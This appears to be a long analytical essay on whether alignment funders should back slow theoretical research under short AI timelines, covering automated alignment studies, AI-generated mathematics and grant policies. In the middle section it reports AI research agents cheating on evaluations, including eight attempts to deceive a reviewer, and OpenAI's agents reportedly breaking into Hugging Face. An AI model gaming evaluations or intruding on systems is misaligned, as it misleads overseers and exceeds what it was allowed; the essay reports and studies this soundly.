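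Who is right about computing power depends on the problem. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the Navier-Stokes problem took a large swarm of AI agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, while nearly all the results OpenAI released in October came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Kosoy's group could not have paid for the swarm, but it could probably afford many single-agent attempts if a company would sell it a model that good.

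### Whether unfinished theory would help

Charbel-Raphaël, also replying to Nesov, accepted that giving a future AI half a paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing, but he estimated that short timelines make long-horizon research about a tenth as useful. He argued that work on such theory takes time away from testing current models and from policy, and he was highly sceptical that the theory was the best thing to leave for AI to build on.

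He didn't explain how he arrived at a factor of ten. If late work keeps a tenth of its value, the required multiple for a project due in January 2033 falls from nearly 4 to about 3 on the even-odds version of the November forecast. It falls to about 2.3 if late work keeps a quarter of its value, and to about 1.6 if it keeps half.

These estimates matter much more for an agenda that people have no hope of finishing first, since all of its value comes from the hand-off. On Charbel-Raphaël's figure, it would have to be ten times as valuable as the fast project, but only twice as valuable if the hand-off preserved half its value. Nesov's argument most strengthens the case for the slowest agendas, which are also the ones for which a funder most needs to know whether his premises are true.

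Charbel-Raphaël also worried that current agent foundations research might point in the wrong direction. If so, passing it on to AI could entrench bad ideas, and it might be better to give AI less but higher-quality guidance, mainly about methods and verification. Nesov's post contains a partial answer, that the alternative is to rely more on the AI's judgement, which can also be wrong. A group can also reduce the danger by passing on its failures. The counterexample in the hypothetical grant, for instance, would keep an AI from repeating the same failed approach.

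His last objection was that people who already work on slow theory have a motive to believe an argument that makes their work relevant again. This is a good reason for a funder to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make any of the premises false.

### Trusting the results

Kumar mainly objected that the proposal assumes powerful AI will have few goals of its own. An AI capable of finishing a difficult research programme might not want to finish it honestly. Someone replied that AI can be that passive, since current systems are. That reply was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. ITPro reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in makes it unwise to rely on those agents being passive, though it doesn't show that they had lasting goals.

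Even an AI with no hidden aims could produce research that misleads people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Deciding what an experiment implies about a much more capable system is a fuzzy task, unlike proving a theorem, and people's judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong. If developers train AI to produce work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice.

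Bowkis and colleagues add that AI makes mistakes no human researcher would. An agent testing a model for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model. AI researchers built from the same model are also likely to make the same errors. Suppose three arguments for a system's safety each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong. All three fail together once in a thousand times if their errors are independent, but they can fail together as often as once in ten if they rest on the same mistaken assumption.

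They call choosing research directions another fuzzy task that people supervise badly. Under Nesov's proposal, people would make that choice. In most sciences, later experiments would expose a bad choice, but in alignment research the error might become apparent only after a developer had deployed a misaligned AI.

### Alignment problems that have a score

AI systems already do some alignment research with very little help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the three researchers work at or with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8.

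For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to raise a small open model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks at once. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and sent the result to a separate evaluator, which rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could read and build on one another's results.

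The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts.

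Chen and colleagues also tested something close to Nesov's premise that human direction improves the work. Thirty runs that started from a human idea performed about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents in both sets had read the same published research, so the test doesn't show that human research is useless to AI. Without their literature survey, the agents working on sycophancy achieved 21 percent of the possible improvement instead of 29 percent, though this compares only one run of each kind. A good record of what a field has learned may help AI more than one expert's suggestion about where to start.

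The published record strongly influenced what the agents tried. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were variations on one existing approach, and for power seeking, 95 percent were. This supports both Nesov's claim that current research will steer future AI and Charbel-Raphaël's fear that it will entrench whatever people happen to believe. But for two other faults, the agents abandoned the standard method when another scored better. A group of AIs working on the definition of an agent would have no score to use in deciding when to switch methods.

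A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to deceive the reviewer. None of the final results came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection and that an AI more intent on reward might manipulate the evaluation itself.

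Their last experiment resembles a hand-off from one AI to a stronger successor. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that raised the score of an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 to 65 percent on an automated alignment audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The audit covered only the same ten faults.

This research is like the work on reward hacking, which people already finish in months. Anthropic titled its announcement *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), but the paper claims success only on "well-characterized" failures. The results provide little evidence on whether AI could complete a long-horizon agenda, but they do weaken the case for paying people to do the fast work that competes with such an agenda for funding. Chen and colleagues report that an agent costs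 about $4 an hour in model use, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

### Open-ended questions

AI did much worse when it had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training set. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and further credits for running experiments.

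The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to fail at it. The agents' reviews of earlier work impressed the authors, and their first hypotheses were similar to the ones the authors had begun with. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and when the hypotheses failed, they made weaker claims instead.

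The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later criticised, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. They behaved like the strict funder, who drops an ambitious idea at the first bad result. An AI given Wentworth's notes on natural abstraction might well do the same.

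The study covered only two papers, and its graders knew that AI had written them, so it can't support precise conclusions. A second system, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all the failures on one of the questions. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

A newer study, *Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026), found the same weak point. When people directed AI research agents in designing new benchmarks, humans were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with the finding that human ideas did not help the agents working on known faults, because those agents already had benchmarks that people had chosen and validated, whereas here the task was to create one.

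Wentworth's agenda resembles these open questions more than it resembles tasks that can be scored. His 2025 update described the search for the next result as wide open, so he has no finished list of problems to give an AI. On present evidence, he can delegate engineering and literature reviews, as Jurkovic's advice suggests, but not yet the choice of which concepts to pursue.

### Mathematics with machine-checked proofs

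The strongest evidence for a hand-off comes from mathematics, where progress in 2026 was very fast. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported new results. The model had generated the arguments, and people helped write them up and translate them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

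On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent. At that rate, a theory team with 50 clearly stated open problems might hope for four or five answers if its problems were typical of the 4,000. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they are typical, because the company has not published the failures.

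The manuscripts are of mixed quality. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the two others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more and that about 42 percent of the main results have a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones, and that he was mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major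 math problems*, he also said that people should treat the claim that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the closest match in alignment. Its results are theorems, and it already has open problems to work on. An AI that can answer research questions in a few hours could plausibly do much of this work. Nesov's first premise therefore no longer looks speculative for this agenda, although the model with the best record is not commercially available.

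An alignment method requires more than a proof, though. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI system or that the formal definition of good behaviour is the one people wanted. The Navier-Stokes result shows that such a gap can occur even in pure mathematics. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Either proof would settle the mathematical question, but engineers who relied on the readable version of an alignment proof could build a system on an argument that no computer had checked.

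Human checking has also become the slow step, as in the calculation above. OpenAI said, according to Mint, that the model needed 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem and 17 more to formalise and verify the proof. Seven weeks after publication, mathematicians were still trying to follow it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of physics, but withheld the text while a committee of five physicists decided whether they were convinced.

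AI may also need less human direction than Nesov's argument assumes, if it can already find worthwhile problems in mathematics. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model made up some of the October questions itself, because they were so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. But a problem in alignment theory has to bear on the safety of real systems as well as be interesting, which mathematics does not require.

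### Preparing an agenda for AI

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects alignment experiments to become automated more or less by default, because they need the same skills as the research that makes AI more capable. Conceptual work, such as deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. He counts benchmark design as conceptual, and thinks that once experiments are easy to run, it will be more important for people to specify what the experiments should measure.

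For Kosoy's group, this could mean stating its open problems in Lean and explaining which features of a real AI each definition is meant to capture. Wentworth would have to start at an earlier stage, with examples that a correct theory of natural abstraction must get right and examples that should refute a wrong one. Either would also help new human recruits, so the work would still be useful if AI came later than expected. A funder could pay for it directly or make it a condition of a grant, as discussed below.

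A group could also test whether its notes would help an AI by using Kirgis and colleagues' method, which needs only a result that the group has obtained and not yet published. The group could give a public model the question that the result answers, several times with the notes and several times without them, then grade the answers without knowing which ones used the notes. If the notes made no difference, the group would have little reason to keep adding to them for the AI's benefit. If they led the model to repeat the group's mistakes, as Charbel-Raphaël fears, the group would find out in time to correct them.

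## How alignment organisations and funders have acted under time pressure

Several organisations had to decide how to use their money and staff while people were still arguing over these calculations. MIRI moved most of its effort from technical research to policy and communication. OpenAI set up a research team with a four-year target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners funded 60 fairly short projects. The foundation Coefficient Giving made a very large grant to Resolution, a new theory organisation.

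These four decisions can't show which policy works best. None has a comparison group, so nobody knows what MIRI's researchers would have found if they had carried on. The sample is also biased, because in each case somebody explained publicly how time affected the decision. A funder who expects AI much later can renew a slow grant without announcing anything. The cases overlap too, because people who ran AISI's programme later founded Resolution. But they do show whether people who believe timelines are short move money from slow research to fast research, as they should if the argument from short timelines is right.

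### MIRI's move to policy

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, MIRI had spent about two decades on technical research when it announced its change of course in 2024. That is longer than even a twice-renewed Howard Hughes appointment. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better, and to explain its own views to a wide audience. It would also keep investing in research, but expected this to be a lower priority.

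MIRI doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time, and it had also become relatively more hopeful that governments would hold back frontier AI for a very long time.

MIRI's other reasons had little to do with timelines. Two of its leading figures, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, believed that people should find ways to enhance their intelligence before attempting technical alignment. According to Longterm Wiki, MIRI also said its main research initiative had "largely failed". Policy work had come to look more promising, because the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the risk of extinction. MIRI wants a very long halt, so it evidently thinks the research needs much more than a few extra years. Its decision therefore reflects its view of how hard alignment is at least as much as its view of when AI will arrive.

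Late in 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team replied to a forum post by Roko with a list of the institute's current work, which included a new technical governance team, a communications team, some work in Washington and alignment research, though much less than before. According to a summary of its end-of-year update, MIRI had two years of funding in reserve. The halt to frontier AI development that MIRI wanted had not happened by late November 2026.

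MIRI accepted most of the argument from short timelines but rejected its conclusion. It tried to raise the chance that everyone's research would be ready before transformative AI, rather than moving its own money to alignment work that produces results quickly. A rough calculation shows why somebody who values slow research might do the same. Suppose MIRI had supplied 5 percent of the field's slow research, and all of that research was due in January 2033. Under Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, the research had a 37 percent chance of being ready in time. If late work is worth nothing, MIRI could make up for its own lost research by raising that chance to 39 percent, which would require delaying transformative AI by about four months. The calculation doesn't show whether one institute could cause such a delay.

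One commenter on the update expected MIRI to gain little political influence and to discourage people from doing technical research. Another, writing about copying human minds into computers, argued that a temporary pause would be more useful if a field of trained researchers already existed to use it. That argument applies equally well to alignment theory, and Kosoy has made a similar point.

### OpenAI's four-year team

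In July 2023, OpenAI promised something close to protected support for a research bet within the company. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to steer and control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI called the team its chief basic research bet on the problem and pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then.

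OpenAI's Superalignment team had four years to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, put the target date at mid-2027 in a 2023 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 24). OpenAI thought superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive before the end of the decade, in which case the schedule left a margin of three years at most.

OpenAI's pledge of computing power was less generous than it may sound, because it was a share of what the company had in July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, the pledged amount would fall to 10 percent of the total after one year and 2.5 percent after three.

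OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left the company. That month, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

Short timelines explain why the target was four years, but not why the effort ended after ten months. Superintelligence had not arrived, and ten months was too short to find out whether a four-year research plan would work. The known circumstances are the loss of both leaders and, according to Fortune, the missing resources. These concern staffing and company priorities, and don't show whether the research was too slow.

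This case shows how fragile the advance commitment in Manso's theory can be. A company that could use the same computers for its products always has a reason to break that commitment. If a sponsor has a 20 percent chance each year of cancelling a project for reasons of its own, a four-year project has a 41 percent chance of being finished and a one-year project has an 80 percent chance. The four-year project would have to be about twice as valuable as the one-year project to be worth choosing, even if AI were certain not to arrive for a century. Researchers inside a company may need to worry about cancellation as much as about when AI will arrive.

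OpenAI has since committed $7.5 million to AISI's Alignment Project, partly to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*).

### The Alignment Project's short grants

UK AISI runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of other governments, charities and companies. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million, and new partners raised the total to £27 million by February 2026. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and supported 60. The recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford group trying to make the results of AI training more predictable.

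UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last six to 24 months, or four to six months if AISI funds them directly. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. If researchers can't complete the project and don't have a valid reason, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. Researchers can request more money but may not get it.

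The hypothetical theory group could meet these terms, though with difficulty. It could include the search for a mathematician in its timetable, because AISI allows time for recruitment. It could also submit a paper on the counterexample as one of its results. But even a 24-month grant would end just after the group refuted its main approach and a year before it proved its first theorem.

When the fund launched, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, said in a UK government press release that progress on alignment was too slow. Yet the fund told applicants that it had no preference between immediate and longer-term impact, or between theory and experiment.

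The alignment team at UK AISI responded to time pressure by dividing the work. In its research agenda, the team planned to sketch a complete argument that an AI system is safe, then look for gaps in it. Many of the gaps could become well-defined problems in established subjects such as theoretical computer science, and specialists who had never worked on alignment could solve them in parallel. The team thought there were already enough problems for ten times as many theorists, and that most of the problems could be worked on without waiting for progress on the others.

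If that is right, an agenda containing decades of work could still finish quickly, but it would take at least as long as the steps that must be done in order. Suppose an agenda contains 60 years of work for one team, and six of those years consist of such steps. Sixty teams could do the other 54 years of work in less than a year, but the agenda would still take six years. This is Ord's point about serial depth. AISI's short grants suit the separate problems much better than the steps that must be done in order. The alignment team also acknowledged that it was still far from being able to make the kind of safety argument it wanted.

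In February 2026, AISI said that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Irving had meanwhile announced that he was leaving AISI and would start a non-profit, which other members of the alignment team joined. He gave family reasons for leaving in *Reflections on AISI*. The missing round could equally be due to these departures or to a change of mind about timelines, so it isn't good evidence of either.

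Whatever the cause, a researcher who had planned on a second grant from the fund had to look for funding elsewhere. Splitting a long agenda into short projects works only if someone funds each successive project.

### Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution

The non-profit that Irving helped to start launched in June 2026 as Sequent and soon changed its name to Resolution. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) described its plan as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. In July, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to it. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this its biggest technical AI safety grant so far (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). The commitment is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's entire first round.

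Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Neither condition requires early research results. Resolution did not announce how long the money is meant to last. When it launched, it hoped to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If it had 60 staff and spent $600,000 per person per year, including computing costs, the base would last three years.

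The founders of Resolution think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, and use two to three years as an example of a short timeline. They still want more theory, because they doubt that AI companies' experiments can justify confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. They also think AI is now good enough at mathematics and programming to speed up theoretical research. Theory provides an extra check on the AI's work, because an attempted proof can expose a mistaken idea, as an experiment can.

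Their research areas include learning theory, game theory, and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors). They concede that all their bets could fail. Five bets, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, would have a 41 percent chance of producing at least one success. But the bets are not independent if they all need AI to speed up the work, and the founders are not confident that it will do so in time.

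They also cite time pressure as a reason to put everyone in one organisation. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they have only six chances to learn from one another, whereas colleagues who talk every week have more than 150. The same advantage of short learning cycles appeared in the extension of Manso's model. Working in one organisation is also a change of method for people who had just helped to spread £27 million over 60 separate projects, though Resolution plans to fund some outside research.

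Coefficient Giving moved fast, taking six weeks from the first conversation to the confirmed grant. AISI had allowed 14 to 16 weeks between opening its fund and telling applicants the result. But the argument about timelines comes from Resolution, which had an obvious interest in persuading the funder. Coefficient Giving may have had other reasons, such as confidence in the founders.

By December 2026 the grant was five months old, and it was too early to judge the research. OpenAI's October results had made it more plausible that AI could do much of the mathematics, as the founders assumed. OpenAI had not released the model behind those results, which supported the founders' warning that independent researchers might have to wait for the best systems. Resolution plans to invest in security partly to persuade companies to give it earlier access, an investment that a group the size of Kosoy's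 could hardly make.

The grant clearly shows that people with short timelines need not give up on theory, but it offers much less support for patience. Resolution's founders are looking for theorists who agree that the work has to move quickly, and they hope to apply ideas from long-horizon agendas to existing language models well before those agendas are complete. They are trying to increase *R*, the value that work keeps if it is unfinished when the deadline arrives. They are also betting on something like Nesov's hand-off, except that people would work alongside the AI throughout.

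Training new researchers may suffer more than theory does. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that recruiting experienced researchers will leave fewer openings for beginners elsewhere. The Alignment Project doesn't pay for training either and expects teams to have the necessary skills already, although this may be an ordinary rule for government grants. Both policies are almost the opposite of Ord's 2014 advice to build up the field first.

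### How long alignment grants last

Alignment grants with published terms tend to be much shorter than a Howard Hughes appointment. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes a two-year award of $412,500 for work on making AI systems safer. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* describes an older grant that also lasted two years. In the neighbouring field of AI governance, *Request for Proposals* offers one or two years of funding.

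| Grant or programme | Length | What is known about further money |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, funded directly by AISI | 4–6 months recommended | Possible, with no guarantee |
| Alignment Project in general | 6–24 months recommended | Possible, with no guarantee |
| Coefficient Giving to Waterloo and Carleton researchers, 2025 | 2 years | No renewal terms announced |
| Open Philanthropy to the Alignment Research Center, 2022 | 2 years | Followed an earlier grant eight months before |
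| AI governance call for proposals | 1–2 years | Renewal or expansion possible if the project succeeds |
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution, 2026 | Not announced | $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs |

A short grant doesn't always mean a short commitment. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment methods, received its two-year grant eight months after the previous one. The grant was for general support, so it was not tied to a single project. A funder who keeps renewing such grants can be as patient as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. But researchers don't know in advance that their grants will be renewed, and in the lemonade experiment the threat of early termination made people explore less.

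A five-year agenda would need three two-year grants in a row. Even if a funder renewed 70 percent of its grants, the chance of getting both renewals would be only about one in two. The governance call ties renewal to success, which is reasonable for a project that should show results within two years but would end the hypothetical theory group's work.

Rejected applications would be the best evidence of how much timelines influence funders, but funders mostly keep their reasons private. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications and told applicants it would not give individual feedback on rejections. Some of those proposals may have been too slow and others were surely weak, but without the reasons, outsiders can't tell how much slow research the fund rejected because of time pressure.

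## Combining fast kill criteria with protected long bets

A foundation can set different terms for different grants. Teams that test current models could have nine months to show a measured improvement, while a theory group could have five years with no penalty for bad early results. Azoulay and Li (2020), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, advise science funders to think in portfolios like this, backing a variety of approaches and accepting that many projects will fail. An alignment funder also has to decide how much of its money it can commit to long, protected grants, and what to do with those grants if AI timelines start to look shorter.

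### Dividing the money

Let *F* be the share of the money that goes to fast work, *L* the share that goes to slow work, and *s* the survival probability of the slow work. Under logarithmic returns, which suit problems of unknown difficulty, each doubling of the money adds the same chance of success. Suppose that success in either kind of work would be equally valuable and that fast work always finishes in time. The funder should then choose the shares that maximise

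ln *F* + *s* × ln *L*, with *F* + *L* = 1.

A little more money adds value at a rate of 1/*F* in fast work and *s*/*L* in slow work. The best split makes these rates equal, so *L* = *s* × *F*, and the slow share is

*s* / (1 + *s*).

This gives slow work 44 percent of the money at a survival probability of 0.8, 23 percent at 0.3 and 9 percent at 0.1. For work due in January 2033, the share is 42 percent on Ord's forecast, 27 percent on Kokotajlo's earlier one, and 20 percent on the even-odds version of the November forecast. Shorter timelines shrink the slow share gradually, with no sudden drop to zero.

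Fast work can also come too late. If its survival probability is *f*, the slow share becomes *s*/(*f* + *s*). On the even-odds November forecast, a project due in January 2029 has only a 50 percent chance of arriving in time. This raises the share for work due in 2033 from 20 to 34 percent.

If slow work is *k* times as promising as fast work, the share becomes *ks*/(1 + *ks*). The factor *k* depends on how valuable success would be, how likely it is that the approach can work at all, and how uncertain the problem's difficulty is. For example, if the plausible difficulty of the slow problem spans four orders of magnitude and that of the fast one spans two, each doubling of effort adds half as much to the chance of solving the slow problem, which halves *k*.

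### One funder in a larger field

These shares describe what the whole field should spend. In his essay for Forethought, Ord similarly asks funders to think about the shape of the community's entire portfolio. A foundation that applies the formula only to its own budget can make a large mistake.

Suppose that over the next three years other funders will spend $95 million on fast work and $5 million on slow work. A new foundation has $10 million, and the survival probability is 30 percent. Slow work should get 23 percent of the combined $110 million, or about $25 million. Other funders will provide only $5 million of that, so the foundation should spend its whole $10 million on slow work. By the logarithmic measure, this does 1.7 times as much good as giving 77 percent of the new money to fast work and 23 percent to slow work, and 3.3 times as much as spending it all on fast work. The foundation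 should give everything to slow work as long as the survival probability is at least about 16 percent.

The answer depends more on how promising the slow work is.

| Promise of slow work relative to fast work | Amount slow work should get, out of $110 million | Best use of the new $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $25.4 million | All to slow work |
| One third | $10 million | $5 million to each |
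| One tenth | $3.2 million | All to fast work |

A foundation therefore needs a rough count of what others spend and an honest opinion of the research. Spreading $5 million over 20 theory groups could also leave each with less than some agendas need to produce anything, so funding two or three adequately is safer.

### Stopping an approach and keeping the researcher

Stopping weak projects early frees money for better ones. But the threat of being stopped also changes what researchers are willing to try.

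Manso studied this threat in a version of his model in which a researcher can use a known method, try a new one, or coast. Dismissing people after a first failure makes coasting less attractive, but it also makes the known method more attractive, because that method fails less often. If the new method takes little extra effort, coasting is the main danger and the threat helps. If it takes a lot of extra effort, the threat mainly drives people back to the known method. In that case the employer does better by promising to keep people after a failure, even if dismissing them would look cheaper once they had failed.

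Manso considers a case in which only the employer can see how the first period went. A researcher repeating a known method doesn't need that information, but one who is exploring does, because they plan to continue after a success and change course after a failure. An employer who wants exploration therefore has to give prompt feedback on the results without punishing the researcher for them.

Manso also finds that a series of short contracts can't replace a long one. A short contract can reward only what happens while it lasts. Paying for early success encourages people to use the known method, and paying for early failure encourages them to coast, so the employer has to promise in advance to reward later success. If the new method is demanding enough, no series of short contracts will give anyone enough reason to try it. A five-year grant that the funder can cancel each year for poor results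 has much the same weakness.

A funder can avoid most of this conflict by applying the kill criterion to the approach and the protection to the researchers. When a method fails its test, the researchers stop working on it but keep their salaries long enough to start something else, as Howard Hughes investigators did after losing their appointments.

Researchers also have to believe a funder's promise to tolerate failure. Manso describes how Bank of America tested new services in 25 branches and told the team responsible to expect 30 percent of its tests to fail. Only 10 percent failed in the first year. The team's leader said the team was trying to win over the rest of the bank and feared that too many failures would count against it. Executives considered raising the target to 40 percent to make it clearer that failure was acceptable. An alignment funder could announce how many fast projects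 it expects to stop, and treat a much lower number as a sign that applicants are avoiding risky projects.

### Kill criteria for theory

A fast project's kill criterion can be a measured effect by a set date. A team with a new remedy for reward hacking might have nine months to halve a model's rate of misbehaviour without a noticeable loss of general ability. The tests should include some the team has never seen, because a remedy can hide a fault without removing it.

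A theory group can't sensibly promise a theorem by a date, but it can list the questions it hopes to settle, the assumptions it depends on, and the people who ought to be able to use its results. The funder can then agree to stop the work if the group has settled none of its questions after two years. Finding that the answer is no has to count as settling a question, because otherwise the group will avoid the questions most likely to show that its approach is wrong.

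Another reason to stop is that someone has refuted an assumption that every remaining approach needs. The counterexample in the hypothetical theory grant refuted no such assumption, so it counts as a settled question.

A group could still spend years settling questions that matter to nobody else. After three or four years, the funder should ask whether anyone outside the group has built on its results, for example by using a definition to design an experiment or by extending a proof. Asking this after one year would be unfair, since a small field has few readers and they need time to learn the material.

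### Six years, then four more

The Danish National Research Foundation, an independent body that the Danish parliament established in 1991, has long combined protected funding with review. It spends most of its money on Centers of Excellence, which are research groups with about 30 staff on average, in any subject from medicine to the humanities. The foundation's *DNRF Self-assessment* (2025) describes the terms. A center receives up to 10 million kroner a year for six years. Three foreign experts review it in the fifth year, and it can then win four more years of funding.

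The foundation's staff and board members also visit each center every year to discuss its progress and problems, but the foundation does not use these conversations in later funding decisions. This is close to the feedback without punishment that Manso recommends. The foundation used to offer two five-year terms, and lengthened the first to encourage centers to take more risks.

Very few centers lose their funding. Of 50 that started between 2006 and 2018, four closed during the first term and two after the review. Of the 46 centers that reached the review, 44 passed, or 96 percent, compared with about 85 percent at the first Howard Hughes review. Outside evaluators worried in 2013 that the low number of closures meant the board was unwilling to take risks. The foundation replied that centers are good at finding a new direction when a plan fails, and that making the second term harder to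 win might discourage risk in the first. The number of closures can't settle this disagreement, because it would be low whether the centers adapted well or the board was too lenient.

The evidence on results is favourable but weak. *Centers of Excellence from the Danish National Research Foundation 1993-2005* (Alnor, Schneider and Degn, 2023) covers the first 44 centers, which had to pass a review after about five years to receive a second term. Its surveys and interviews suggested that stable, flexible money had made researchers more willing to take risks, and most of the centers produced papers with above-average citations. But the foundation commissioned the study, and it had chosen researchers who were already strong, so the citations don't show how much the protection helped.

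Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016) found that over a ten-year grant, performance fell in the largest Danish centers and rose among the smaller half. This is a reason to divide protected money among a few modest-sized groups instead of giving it all to one large group, though these centers are much larger than most alignment theory groups.

The Danish foundation has also found its outside reviewers too positive, because applicants work in the same field and know who the reviewers are. The most specific comments come from the section where reviewers must list three strengths and three weaknesses. Alignment theory is a far smaller field, so a funder there should expect the same problem and ask reviewers to name weaknesses.

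### A real forecast shock

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has already changed a programme because AI advanced faster than it expected. The £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, develops mathematical tools for proving that software and control systems built by AI are safe. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals, up to five teams in one part of the programme spent three and a half months preparing plans, and one non-profit would then receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. ARIA wanted the winner to work from early 2026 to the end of 2027 and report each quarter. Applicants would propose a first draft of their milestones.

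ARIA cancelled the second stage before choosing a winner. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements were consistent with this. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. When he told a colleague that probably no applicant would deserve the award, the colleague suggested stopping immediately, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

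ARIA was more lenient with grants that had already started. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, contracts for the mathematical tools did not change, and existing application projects would run until their scheduled end. ARIA cancelled the next round of application projects but considered extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress.

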